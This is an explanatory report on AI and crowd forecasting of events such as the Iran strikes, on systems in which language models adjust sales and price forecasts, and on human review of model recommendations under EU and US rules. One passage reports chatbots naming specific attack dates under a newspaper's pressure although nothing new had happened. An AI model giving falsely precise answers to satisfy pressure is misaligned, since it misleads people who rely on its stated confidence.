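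The best AI systems are therefore about as good as the best people on questions that resolve within months. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told Hindustan Times that people are still better at forecasting several years ahead, but AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

### Before the invasion of Ukraine

When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22, many specialists thought a full invasion unlikely. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* finds that they mostly reasoned that the Russian government would not order an invasion because it would do enormous harm to the country and to the government itself. They underestimated the government's growing willingness to take risks. These experts had plenty of context, but they relied on an assumption that is also built into models, that decision-makers would weigh risks as they had before.

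*Political Analysis or Fortune-Telling by Crystal-Ball* (2022) examined forecasts and news coverage from the year before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It found warning signs in American and British media, although few analysts predicted the invasion. By mid-January, Metaculus users, who had no special access to information, thought an invasion was more likely than not.

### Before the strikes on Iran

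The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Ten days earlier, MNI's *Probability Of US Strike On Iran Spikes Amid Surge Of Military Assets* reported that prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, implied a 60% chance of an American strike by the end of March. On Good Judgment Open's public forecasting page *Will the US' national military forces attempt to execute a military strike* (2026), the crowd gave a 75% chance of a strike before 26 December. But on 23 February, Polymarket traders gave a 13% chance of a strike by 27 February, according to bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026).

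| Forecast made | Forecasters | Event | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | Metaculus users | Invasion of Ukraine in 2022 | 35% | 0.845 |
| 18 January 2022 | Metaculus users | Same | 52% | 0.461 |
| 22 February 2022 | Metaculus users | Same | 89% | 0.024 |
| 18 February 2026 | Polymarket traders | US strike on Iran by 31 March | 60% | 0.320 |
| 21 February 2026 | Good Judgment Open users | US strike on Iran before 26 December | 75% | 0.125 |
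| 23 February 2026 | Polymarket traders | US strike on Iran by 27 February | 13% | 0.034 |

The last forecast scores well because no strike came by the 27th, even though one came the next morning. That forecast is also consistent with the 60% forecast. If the risk was the same every day, a 60% chance over the 41 days to the end of March means about 2.2% a day, or about 11% over the five days to 27 February. Traders thought an attack was likely but had little idea of the date.

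That is still useful, because a 60% chance of a strike within six weeks is a good reason to buy extra stock or insure a cargo, even if a 2% chance of one tomorrow is too low to justify stopping all shipments tonight. But crowds don't always give this much notice. Before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, the final forecast on Good Judgment Open was only 38%.

In an exercise published on 25 February, The Jerusalem Post pressed four chatbots to name the day of an American attack. Grok chose 28 February, and after the strikes people online said it had "predicted" the war. But ChatGPT had named 1 March and then 3 March, Gemini a window from 4 to 6 March, and Claude, after first refusing, 7 or 8 March. An attack on any day from 28 February to 8 March, except 2 March, would have matched one of their answers. The newspaper pointed out that the answers became more specific under pressure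 although nothing new had happened.

Market prices can also reflect inside information. In the week of the strikes, Polymarket users bet a record $425.4 million on geopolitical questions, and blockchain analysts flagged suspicious trades, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026). Any traders who knew the plans would have made the prices more informative, even if their bets were unethical.

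### An index of tension

Companies and central banks often want a number for geopolitical danger that they can put into a model. The most widely used one comes from Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello, economists at the Federal Reserve, who describe it in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (2022). A computer searches ten newspapers for articles that mention wars, terrorism or military tension in certain combinations of words. The index compares their share of all articles with the usual share:

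$$\text{GPR}_t = 100 \times \frac{\text{share of articles in month } t}{\text{average share, 1985–2019}}$$

If 2% of articles usually qualify and 5% do this month, the index is 250.

Caldara and Iacoviello also publish separate indices for threats and for acts. The index of acts rises only once an attack or war is in the news. The index of threats can rise earlier, but it also rises in crises that end peacefully. Suppose it doubles in twenty months, and a major war begins soon after two of them. A doubling then implies a 10% chance of war, which is useful but doesn't show which day the war would start. The index also measures newspapers' attention, so it can fall during a war if editors turn to other stories.

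The Geopolitical Risk index is more useful for studying economic effects. Caldara and Iacoviello found that high readings tend to come before lower investment and employment. Threats alone can have this effect, because a firm may delay building a factory whether or not war comes.

### The event and its effect

A planner can know that a strike is likely without knowing how it will affect prices or demand. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, oil prices jumped but fell back within days, because Iran's response was limited and a ceasefire followed. In 2026 Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and American crude rose by half in a month. A trader who foresaw the 2026 attack but expected oil prices to move as they had in 2025 would have badly misjudged them. Many hedge funds lost money on interest-rate bets in March 2026, although the risk of war had been public for weeks.

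Suppose a planner correctly gives a strike a 60% chance and expects it to cut sales by 30 units. To minimise squared error, the planner should lower the forecast by 0.6 × 30 = 18 units. The table shows the expected squared error if a strike would cut sales by 30 units, as the planner expects, and if it would cut them by only 10.

| True fall in sales if the strike comes | Forecast unchanged | Forecast lowered by 18 |
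|---|---|---|
| 30 units | 540 | 216 |
| 10 units | 60 | 168 |

The adjustment in the bottom row nearly triples the error, even though the probability was exactly right. A company that buys forecasts from superforecasters or an AI system therefore still needs people who know its customers and suppliers. If the company can wait, it may do better to write two plans and choose between them once it knows the outcome.

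Language models may be weaker at this second step. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which the models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters.

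*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers questioned language models about the Iran war at 11 points between 27 February and 6 March, using only news available at each point. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about politics, where many governments were sending ambiguous signals. But how long an oil shock lasts also depends on politics. The models initially predicted rapid containment and only later shifted towards predicting a longer conflict. A planner who relied on the early predictions would have treated the rise in oil prices as brief, but prices were still climbing in September.

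## Language models that read the news alongside the numbers

A language model can read the announcement of a strike, which a sales model can't use unless someone has added a column for strikes to its data. A company could let a language model adjust base forecasts, as planners do now. To do this well, the language model has to find the relevant text, ignore the rest and work out how far to move the forecast.

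### Forecasts that depend on a text

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether language models can use text as well as past figures to make forecasts. The team wrote 71 forecasting tasks by hand, mostly with real data on subjects such as traffic, electricity, unemployment and cash withdrawals. Each task combines past figures with a short text that a forecaster needs for a good forecast. In one task, withdrawals from a cash machine will fall to zero on certain days because customers will be unable to reach it, and a forecaster can learn this only from the text.

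Each model produced 25 possible futures for every version of a task. The benchmark compares them with the outcome using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X - x| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

Here x is the outcome, and X and X′ are two random draws from the forecast. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error. The benchmark averages the CRPS separately over the days that the text affects and over all other days, then gives the two averages equal weight. If the cash machine is inaccessible on two days out of ten, each of those days counts four times as much as an ordinary day. The benchmark also adds a penalty when a forecast breaks a limit stated in the text, such as a maximum capacity.

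The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 0.159 (lower is better), which was 67.1% better than its score without the text. The best purely numerical model scored 0.326. Without the text, language models no longer clearly beat numerical ones, so their advantage came mainly from the text. GPT-4o ranked slightly higher than Llama on the average task but had a worse overall score, 0.274, because a few of its forecasts missed by at least five times the range of the outcome. The smallest model tested did worse with the text than without it.

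The researchers wrote the texts to be relevant, and in some tasks they changed the numbers to match them. The benchmark therefore shows that a language model can use a relevant fact when someone supplies it. Most real news is irrelevant to any one forecast, and some of it is wrong.

### One forecast from start to finish

Most newer systems keep the numerical model, which produces a base forecast from past figures. A language model looks up news, calendars or notes about the coming period, then adjusts the base forecast within limits that the software enforces.

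Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, built such a system at the travel company Trip.com and tried it on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. The language model works in a table with columns for the date, actual sales, base forecast and final forecast, and it can edit only the final forecast. It can multiply, add to or cap the figures over a range of dates, or replace the figures for particular days. It must record its evidence and a confidence level for each change. The software rejects edits to past sales or the base forecast, but the checks the researchers list do not limit the size of a change.

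In one test, the system forecast sales for the 126 days from 31 December 2025. The base forecast, from Google's general-purpose numerical model TimesFM, was 1,012.5 for 1 January and 1,057.0 for 2 January. The units are arbitrary because the researchers had rescaled the sales figures.

The language model looked up both dates in a holiday calendar and found that both were public holidays. It then retrieved sales from a year earlier, which were 807.6 on 1 January 2025, a holiday, and 1,336.5 the next day, a normal working day. Dividing one by the other gives

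$$\frac{807.6}{1336.5} \approx 0.60.$$

The base forecast showed no sign of a holiday dip, so the language model multiplied both days by 0.60:

$$1012.5 \times 0.60 = 607.5 \qquad 1057.0 \times 0.60 = 634.2$$

It recorded a confidence of 0.7, the level for one strong piece of evidence, and made no change to 3 January. Over the three-day holiday, the average error fell from 304 to 28.

The table shows average errors for the whole test. Prophet is an older numerical model that had been given the holiday dates.

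| Period | Prophet | TimesFM | TimesFM after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year (3 days) | 241 | 304 | 28 |
| Spring Festival (9 days) | 509 | 743 | 89 |
| Qingming (3 days) | 199 | 324 | 169 |
| Labour Day (5 days) | 188 | 516 | 59 |
| All 126 days | 183 | 260 | 186 |

The revised forecast was far better on holidays but no better than Prophet overall. On the 106 ordinary days, the figures imply an average error of about 205 for TimesFM, with or without the changes, and about 153 for Prophet. Applying the same holiday corrections to a better base forecast would probably have beaten both.

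The corrections also came almost entirely from the previous year's sales. For Labour Day, the language model copied the 2025 figures day by day. A fixed rule could do that too, and Liao and colleagues did not compare their system with one. A language model should have a larger advantage with events that nobody has written a rule for, but this test included no such events.

### How much weight the text should get

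Nexus, a system from Google, limits the language model's influence according to its past accuracy. Das, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, describe how it makes a numerical base forecast and two forecasts that draw on news. One of these starts from the overall shape of the coming period, and the other works step by step from recent events. Nexus tries all three on earlier periods and gives more weight to those with smaller errors. Leaving out correlations between errors, the forecast for one day is

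$$\hat{y} = \frac{b/(0.25\,v_b) + q_1/v_1 + q_2/v_2}{1/(0.25\,v_b) + 1/v_1 + 1/v_2}$$

where b is the base forecast, q₁ and q₂ are the news-based forecasts, and each v is the variance of that forecast's past errors. The researchers chose the factor of 0.25 in advance, and it makes the base forecast count four times as much as its record alone would justify.

Suppose the base forecast is 100 units and both news-based forecasts are 70 because of a strike. If all three have been equally accurate in the past, Nexus's combined forecast is (4 × 100 + 70 + 70)/6 = 90. If sales then fall to 70, the combined forecast has dropped by only a third of the amount it should have. The weights of the news-based forecasts are based on their past accuracy, mostly in ordinary weeks when reading the news made little difference. Companies have the same problem when they average every planner's forecast with the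 software's.

Nexus was still more accurate than its parts in most tests. The main data came from LEAF, a benchmark that pairs figures with dated reports of events (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026). The table gives average errors for forecasts of weather and electricity three days ahead and of prices seven trading days ahead.

| Method | Temperature | Electricity demand | Share prices | Commodity prices |
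|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ready-made numerical model | 2.66 °C | 6.2% | 3.11% | 3.70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the event reports | 3.07 °C | 6.9% | 3.41% | 3.93% |
| Nexus, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.97 °C | 5.3% | 2.99% | 3.43% |

Gemini did worse than the numerical models even though it had the reports. Combining the two helped because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. On weather and electricity, the errors of the news-based forecasts had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.51 with those of the numerical models. Some of the large gain on temperature may come from meteorologists' own forecasts, which weather news usually includes.

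For shares and commodities, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.88 and the gains were small. A model trained specifically on share prices was slightly better than Nexus at forecasting seven days ahead. Tan and colleagues found that repeating the last price predicted prices better than every method they tried. Das and colleagues don't include this comparison. Traders read the same news, so prices have usually moved before a forecaster can use it.

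Nexus did much better on 245 other series, where its error was 73% below that of the best numerical model. Each series came with one description of a shock, a lasting change or an announced event. As in *Context is Key*, someone had already picked out the relevant fact.

### Learning from past adjustments

In *JudgeCast*, the language model GPT-5 mini rates how each outside factor should affect the base forecast, on a five-point scale from strongly down to strongly up. It then turns the ratings into a numerical adjustment. Once the outcome is known, the model writes four alternative sets of ratings, and the system tests which set would have led to the best adjustment. It stores that set as an example for later forecasts only if the adjusted forecast would have been more accurate than the base forecast.

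Across electricity prices in five markets, electricity demand and Rossmann shop sales, the average squared error was 16.7% lower than that of the best rival method in each case. The memory made a large difference on two of the data sets, as the squared errors below (in millions) show.

| Version | Electricity demand | Rossmann sales |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecast | 2.89 | 4.55 |
| Adjusted, with no memory | 3.36 | 4.56 |
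| Adjusted, remembering original adjustments that had helped | 3.22 | 7.26 |
| Adjusted, remembering the re-examined ratings | 2.39 | 3.23 |

Keeping only past successes in memory made the Rossmann forecasts 59% worse than the unadjusted base forecast. An adjustment can succeed for the wrong reason, as when a promotion raises sales less than expected but good weather makes up the difference. The adjustment then looks right, but the stored explanation is wrong. Even the re-examined ratings may be wrong about the cause, because the system checks only whether the adjusted forecast was close to actual sales.

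JudgeCast uses figures such as expected electricity demand and promotion dates rather than news, and a numerical model can use those figures too. When the researchers gave them directly to Chronos-2, the numerical model behind the base forecasts, its squared error on Nordic electricity prices fell from 25.1 to 15.9, while JudgeCast's was 19.7. JudgeCast did better than Chronos-2 when one input was misaligned by 12 hours, and on three other data sets where the extra inputs had not helped Chronos-2. A company with reliable figures should therefore try them as ordinary inputs before paying for a language model to interpret them.

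### A benefit that came from a missing rule

Karthikeyan, Bid and Pan (2026), in *FACTS-MAS*, forecast the number of houses for sale in 15 American metropolitan areas, using Zillow's weekly data. Their system makes five separate forecasts, based on recent trends, the economy, the season, local characteristics and disasters. It scores each by its improvement over a naive forecast that repeats the last figure:

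$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{error of this forecast}}{\text{error of the naive forecast}}$$

A forecast's weight is proportional to exp(s/0.05), where s is the forecast's median score over past weeks. A forecast with a median score of 0.5 therefore gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a median score of 0.4.

Only the disaster forecast used a language model, GPT-4o mini, which read official disaster declarations and graded the disasters' effect on the housing market. At first, small changes in the instructions could reverse the predicted direction of the effect. The researchers then varied how strongly the grades moved the forecast. The forecast was most accurate when the grades had no effect, with an average error of 5.7%, compared with 9.2% at the strongest effect they tried. Disasters may still affect house sales, but the declarations gave too little detail to show how much.

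The system could also use different weights when interest rates were rising, falling or stable. In an earlier version, this seemed to improve forecasts 13 weeks ahead and to correct a weakness when rates were falling. Karthikeyan and colleagues then found that they had written no rule for conditions missing from the data used to set the weights. If those data contained no period of falling rates, for example, the program gave each of the five forecasts a weight of 20%. These equal weights affected 780 test forecasts and accounted for about a fifth of the apparent improvement 13 weeks ahead. They also produced the apparent correction under falling rates, which the program had no data to learn from.

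The researchers required at least 13 weeks of data for special weights and used the general weights otherwise. They also shuffled the labels for rising, falling and stable rates 200 times. At 13 weeks, 27% of the shuffled versions did at least as well as the true labels, and at 8 weeks 46% did. The researchers concluded there was no evidence that the labels helped.

They then froze the system and wrote down their hypotheses before downloading new data for 2026. The system's average error when forecasting thirteen weeks ahead was 3.0%, compared with 8.4% for the naive forecast. But a single seasonally adjusted smoothing model had an error of 3.1%, so combining five sources of evidence was barely more accurate than using the best one alone.

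### When the model already knows the outcome

A language model trained in 2024 may have read how share prices moved in 2020. If researchers test it on 2020, it can recall the outcome instead of predicting it. This look-ahead leakage makes the model look better in the backtest than it is. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about Kodak, whose shares had tripled after news of a loan to make drug ingredients. The model's prediction for the shares probably came from memory. In Tan and colleagues' tests on the direction of share prices, language models did 147% better on average on data from before their training ended than on later data.

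Leakage can also occur when a search engine returns an article written after the forecast date. When 47 specialists checked 500 cases for LEAF, they found leaks in 43 (8.6%). The number fell to 8 (1.6%) when two language models checked every date.

Even a few leaks can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model is right 36% of the time without leaks, and leaks reveal the answer in 8.6% of cases. Its measured accuracy would be 0.914 × 36% + 8.6% = 41.5%. That false gain of 5.5 points is larger than the 4.2 points that event reports added when Claude Opus 4.6 predicted next-day moves in large companies' shares. With leaks in 1.6% of cases, the false gain would be about one point.

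The safest test uses only outcomes from after the model's training. Das and colleagues left newer models out of their forecasts because those models' training data overlapped with the test period. The newest models therefore always have the shortest test period. The date training ended can also be unclear. One model that Karthikeyan and colleagues used had a documented cutoff of February 2026 but returned June 2024 when they prompted it for the date.

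Researchers who need a longer history can train a series of models, each on text up to a certain date, as in *DatedGPT* (2026). Giving one of these models later text raised its Sharpe ratio in a backtest from 3.20 to 3.65. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes another method, which is to hide company names and dates from the model. This makes it harder for the model to use a memorized outcome, but it also removes legitimate background information about the company.

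A simpler check is to give the model a company's name and a date but no news, and ask which way the shares will move. A model with no information about that date has no basis for an answer, so a confident answer suggests that it has memorized the outcome. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, go further by weakening the influence of memorized outcomes while the model produces its answer. Among five models tested on the shares of five very large companies, the largest average correction cut backtest returns by 67.1%.

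### What the news leaves out

Even a model that passes these tests can't read information that is private or was never written down. A customer may tell a planner by phone that an order is about to be cancelled. Zillow's contractors knew they were turning down repair jobs, and Silicon Valley Bank's depositors may have warned one another in private messages. A search of the news would have found little of this in time.

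Text may also reveal an event without showing how large its effect will be. If an airport on Trip.com's route closed for the first time, the language model could read the announcement but would have no earlier closure from which to calculate a ratio. Khanna and colleagues' method of looking up similar periods made money on Exxon Mobil shares in 2024 as well as on Apple's, but it has the same weakness. It always retrieves the five most similar past days, even if none is much like today.

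A person who knows the airport might make a better guess, but the Trip.com system's instructions give users' input the lowest priority. The results of the system's own earlier changes come first, followed by sales from the same period in past years. A change based only on a user's instruction gets a confidence of 0.3. This is a sensible default because human planners make many groundless adjustments, but during an airport's first closure, the user may be the only source of a useful number.

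### The work that remains for people

People can tell these systems facts that no article contains. *Context is Key* and the 245 series with described events test whether a language model uses such a fact correctly, but not whether employees supply good information. Sales staff who overestimate a promotion's effect in a planning meeting would probably overestimate it just as much in a note to a language model.

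People also set limits on how far the language model can move a forecast. Researchers have tested limits that software calculates from past errors. When Das and colleagues replaced Nexus's weights with equal ones and removed its tuning on past errors, the temperature error rose by 4.4% and the other errors by up to 1.7%. None of the tests of the four newer systems covers a limit chosen by a manager, and such a limit could do harm. For example, a 20% limit would have kept the forecast for 1 January at 810 or more, while the reported errors imply that sales over the holiday were around 600 a day.

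Tan and colleagues tested human checking of the evidence more directly. The LEAF specialists, who had 13.6 years of experience on average, found that 1.6% of the events that had passed the automatic checks were invented and 19% had the wrong date. They agreed with almost 90% of the labels for whether an event was good or bad news for the figure in question, but with only 17.3% of the explanations of how the event would affect it. The researchers therefore left the explanations out of the material they gave the forecasting models. They did not measure whether the specialists' checks made any forecast more accurate.

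A reader without that experience could easily miss such faults. Two language models rated Nexus's explanations above those of Gemini alone, with overall scores of 71% and 74%, but that shows only that the explanations read well. Das and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can make a wrong forecast believable. A reviewer would do better to open the cited source and check that it predates the forecast and that the earlier case resembles the present one. Liao and colleagues leave user approval of high-impact changes to future work, so their results don't show whether a reviewer would catch a bad change.

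## Human review of model recommendations: what the law asks and what experiments find

A European law will require that a person be able to step in when a model scores borrowers, and American bank supervisors have published advice on checking models since 2011. Both help only if reviewers can tell when a model is wrong. Researchers have tested this ability in lenders, stock analysts, judges and child-welfare staff.

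### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Many of the duties in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. One list of these systems, Annex III, covers uses such as hiring, marking exams, granting public benefits, policing and border control. It also includes systems used to assess whether a person is likely to repay a loan, except those used only to detect fraud. It does not include models that score companies, house-price estimates, sales forecasts or trading models.

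Under Article 14, the company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice faults and unexpected results. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Finally, they must be able to override or ignore the output in any particular case and stop the system safely. How far these measures go depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

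The article does not mention events missing from the data, but the duty to understand a model's limits could cover them. A loan officer who knows that a credit model has no input for tariffs understands one of its limits and has the right to override the model on that basis.

Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many of the model's errors they catch. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between the developer and the organisation that uses the system. The developer has to make awareness possible, but the bank decides how many applications each officer reviews in an hour, which probably matters more.

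These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date for these systems, which include credit scoring, as 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products, and says lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. Because the duties do not yet apply, there is no evidence of how well Article 14 works in practice.

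### Guidance for American banks

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of using models (OCC, 2011). The agencies noted that users of almost any model will sometimes override it by ignoring, altering or reversing its output. They told banks to record the reasons for each override and track how it turned out. If staff overrode a model often, or if their overrides consistently improved its results, the model probably needed revision.

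The 2011 guidance went further than forecast value added, because it treated a good record of human adjustments as evidence of a fault in the model. It also warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, as happened with the deposit assumption at Silicon Valley Bank.

The agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the principle of "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who have the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed. It recommends comparing a model's output with what happened. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, this comparison also tests the judgement. The guidance accepts overlays as one response when a model stops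 performing well, but no longer mentions overrides, which the old guidance told banks to track.

Supervisors will not criticize banks solely for ignoring the new guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, and the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

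On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' AI, including the kinds that the April guidance leaves out. For high-consequence uses, examiners may consider whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The framework creates no new requirements for banks either. If a bank stopped tracking overrides because it was no longer advised to, it would lose the records it needs to find out whether its reviewers help.

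### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the requirement then does harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. It also lets the agency and the supplier blame the person who was supposed to catch the error if the system later hurts someone.

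Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using the software at all and to show evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case before the agency could go ahead. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one specialist similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

Defenders of review can reply that removing the reviewer leaves the model's errors in place. If a credit model is wrong about 5% of applicants, and officers catch a fifth of those errors without adding any of their own, the error rate falls to 4%. But this compares using the model with and without review. Green's point is that without the promise of review, the bank might not have been allowed to use the model, or might have had to improve it first.

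Human review has purposes besides accuracy. A rejected applicant may want to explain a gap in employment to someone who can change the decision, and a court may want a person to be accountable for that decision. Green's objection is compatible with these purposes, but they do not justify telling the public that a reviewer makes the system accurate.

The rest of the dispute is about facts, because Green's argument depends on reviewers usually failing.

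### Two opposite faults

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when pilots rely on cockpit alerts and stop looking for problems themselves. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite having information that contradicts it. People are more likely to over-rely on a system when the task is complex or they are under time pressure, and less likely to when they expect to account for their decisions.

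People can also rely on a model too little. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it often starts when someone sees the model make a mistake. Giving people some control over the model's output reduces the aversion. In some experiments, participants knowingly gave up accuracy to get that control.

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks whose answer someone could check at the time, such as diagnosing a fault, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. Credit scoring is also a forecast of what people will do, so aversion may be more common among loan officers than the over-reliance Article 14 warns about.

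### Pooling 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. To compare results on different scales, the researchers used a standardized difference called Hedges' g, which is roughly

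$$g = \frac{\text{average score of the combination} - \text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points below the baseline. The experiments produced 370 such differences.

| Combination compared with | Cases | g | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
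| The better of people and AI | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of people and AI | Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of people and AI | Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of people and AI | People better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of people and AI | AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than both did together. The last two rows matter most for a bank. Where the AI was already better, adding a person made the results clearly worse than the AI's own.

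In one experiment, people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. They saw each case with the AI's answer, and sometimes a note on how accurate the AI was for that type of case. In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%.

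A little algebra shows what went wrong with the hotel reviews. With only two possible answers, a person who overrides the AI is right exactly when the AI was wrong. If people override a share r of the answers and are right in a share q of those overrides, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = r\,q - r\,(1-q) = r\,(2q-1).$$

Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Accuracy on the hotel reviews fell by four percentage points, so if participants overrode one answer in five, only 40% of their overrides were right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it.

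Explanations of the AI's output and displays of its confidence made no significant difference on average. This is a problem for Article 14, which mentions interpretation tools as a way to help reviewers understand the output. Splitting the task in advance, so that people and AI each did separate parts, looked more promising (g = +0.22), but only three experiments tried it, and the result could easily be due to chance.

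These averages are better evidence about ordinary review than about missed context, because in many of the experiments people saw the same text or image as the AI and had no extra information. Some experiments used paid online volunteers and students, and the AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. As models improve, more tasks will presumably move into the bottom row of the table, where a reviewer without extra information does harm.

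### Call screeners who were shown wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied people who did have other information, the staff of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

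The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes calculated scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores that staff should have seen for 11,802 reports and compared them with the decisions staff made. Deliberately giving staff false scores in an experiment would have been unethical.

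Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that band. Among cases that should have carried the top warning, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

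These figures alone do not show that staff noticed the errors. A screener who never looked at the score would also investigate serious cases more often, because the caller described something serious. But staff did use the score. Before they had the tool, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have given the top warning, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The score seems to have influenced their decisions without replacing what they heard on the phone or read in the records.

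Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They corrected them mainly in the top band, where they investigated 57% of the cases that carried the warning by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases with the warning. A study of Maryland courts that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found the reverse. When clerical errors changed the recommended sentences, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but, for violent offences, followed those that were too low. Reviewers may most readily correct the mistake they would most regret, which for a child-welfare worker is leaving a child in danger.

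De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the good results to access to the original records, time to read them, and the staff's experience of making these decisions before the tool existed. They could not test these factors separately. Staff hired since then have always worked with a score and might do worse. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the wrong zeros, or it might have persuaded staff that they did not need to open the records.

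In this case, the tool lacked ordinary facts that it was supposed to have. The study is therefore strong evidence that people can catch faulty inputs, but weaker evidence that they can judge an unprecedented event.

### Lenders and bankers

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with a company whose machine-generated scores help lenders make monthly credit decisions. A random half of the lenders received a slider that let them add their own judgement to the score.

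Lenders with the slider departed from the recommended credit limits. According to the summary in *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021), they then saw larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders. Because the lenders were chosen at random, this is better evidence than the comparison of hedge funds. But each lender chose which customers' limits to adjust, so the results for individual adjustments are less certain than the overall comparison.

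The lenders were businesses that sell on credit. A salesperson may hear that a customer has lost a big contract weeks before the customer misses a payment. The slider also changed the score without replacing the model, much like the merchants' changes at the spare-parts chain.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI model's recommendation. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, meaning facts that do not fit a standard application form. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

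Researchers usually can't see soft information, but in this study the officers had written comments on their decisions. According to a discussion of the paper at ABFER, a finance research network, the comments covered business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations of lawsuits or cash-flow problems. For example, a lawsuit on file might lower a model's score, but the officer might learn that the applicant is suing a customer who never paid. The study observed normal business with no random assignment, so officers may have gathered more soft information on loans where it was likely to be useful.

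CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences* describes a randomized experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams that covered 2 million loan applications in 40 American states. Loans that a machine approved did better on several measures than loans that people approved. This result is consistent with the slider experiment, because lenders who do worse than a model on their own can still know things that improve its score.

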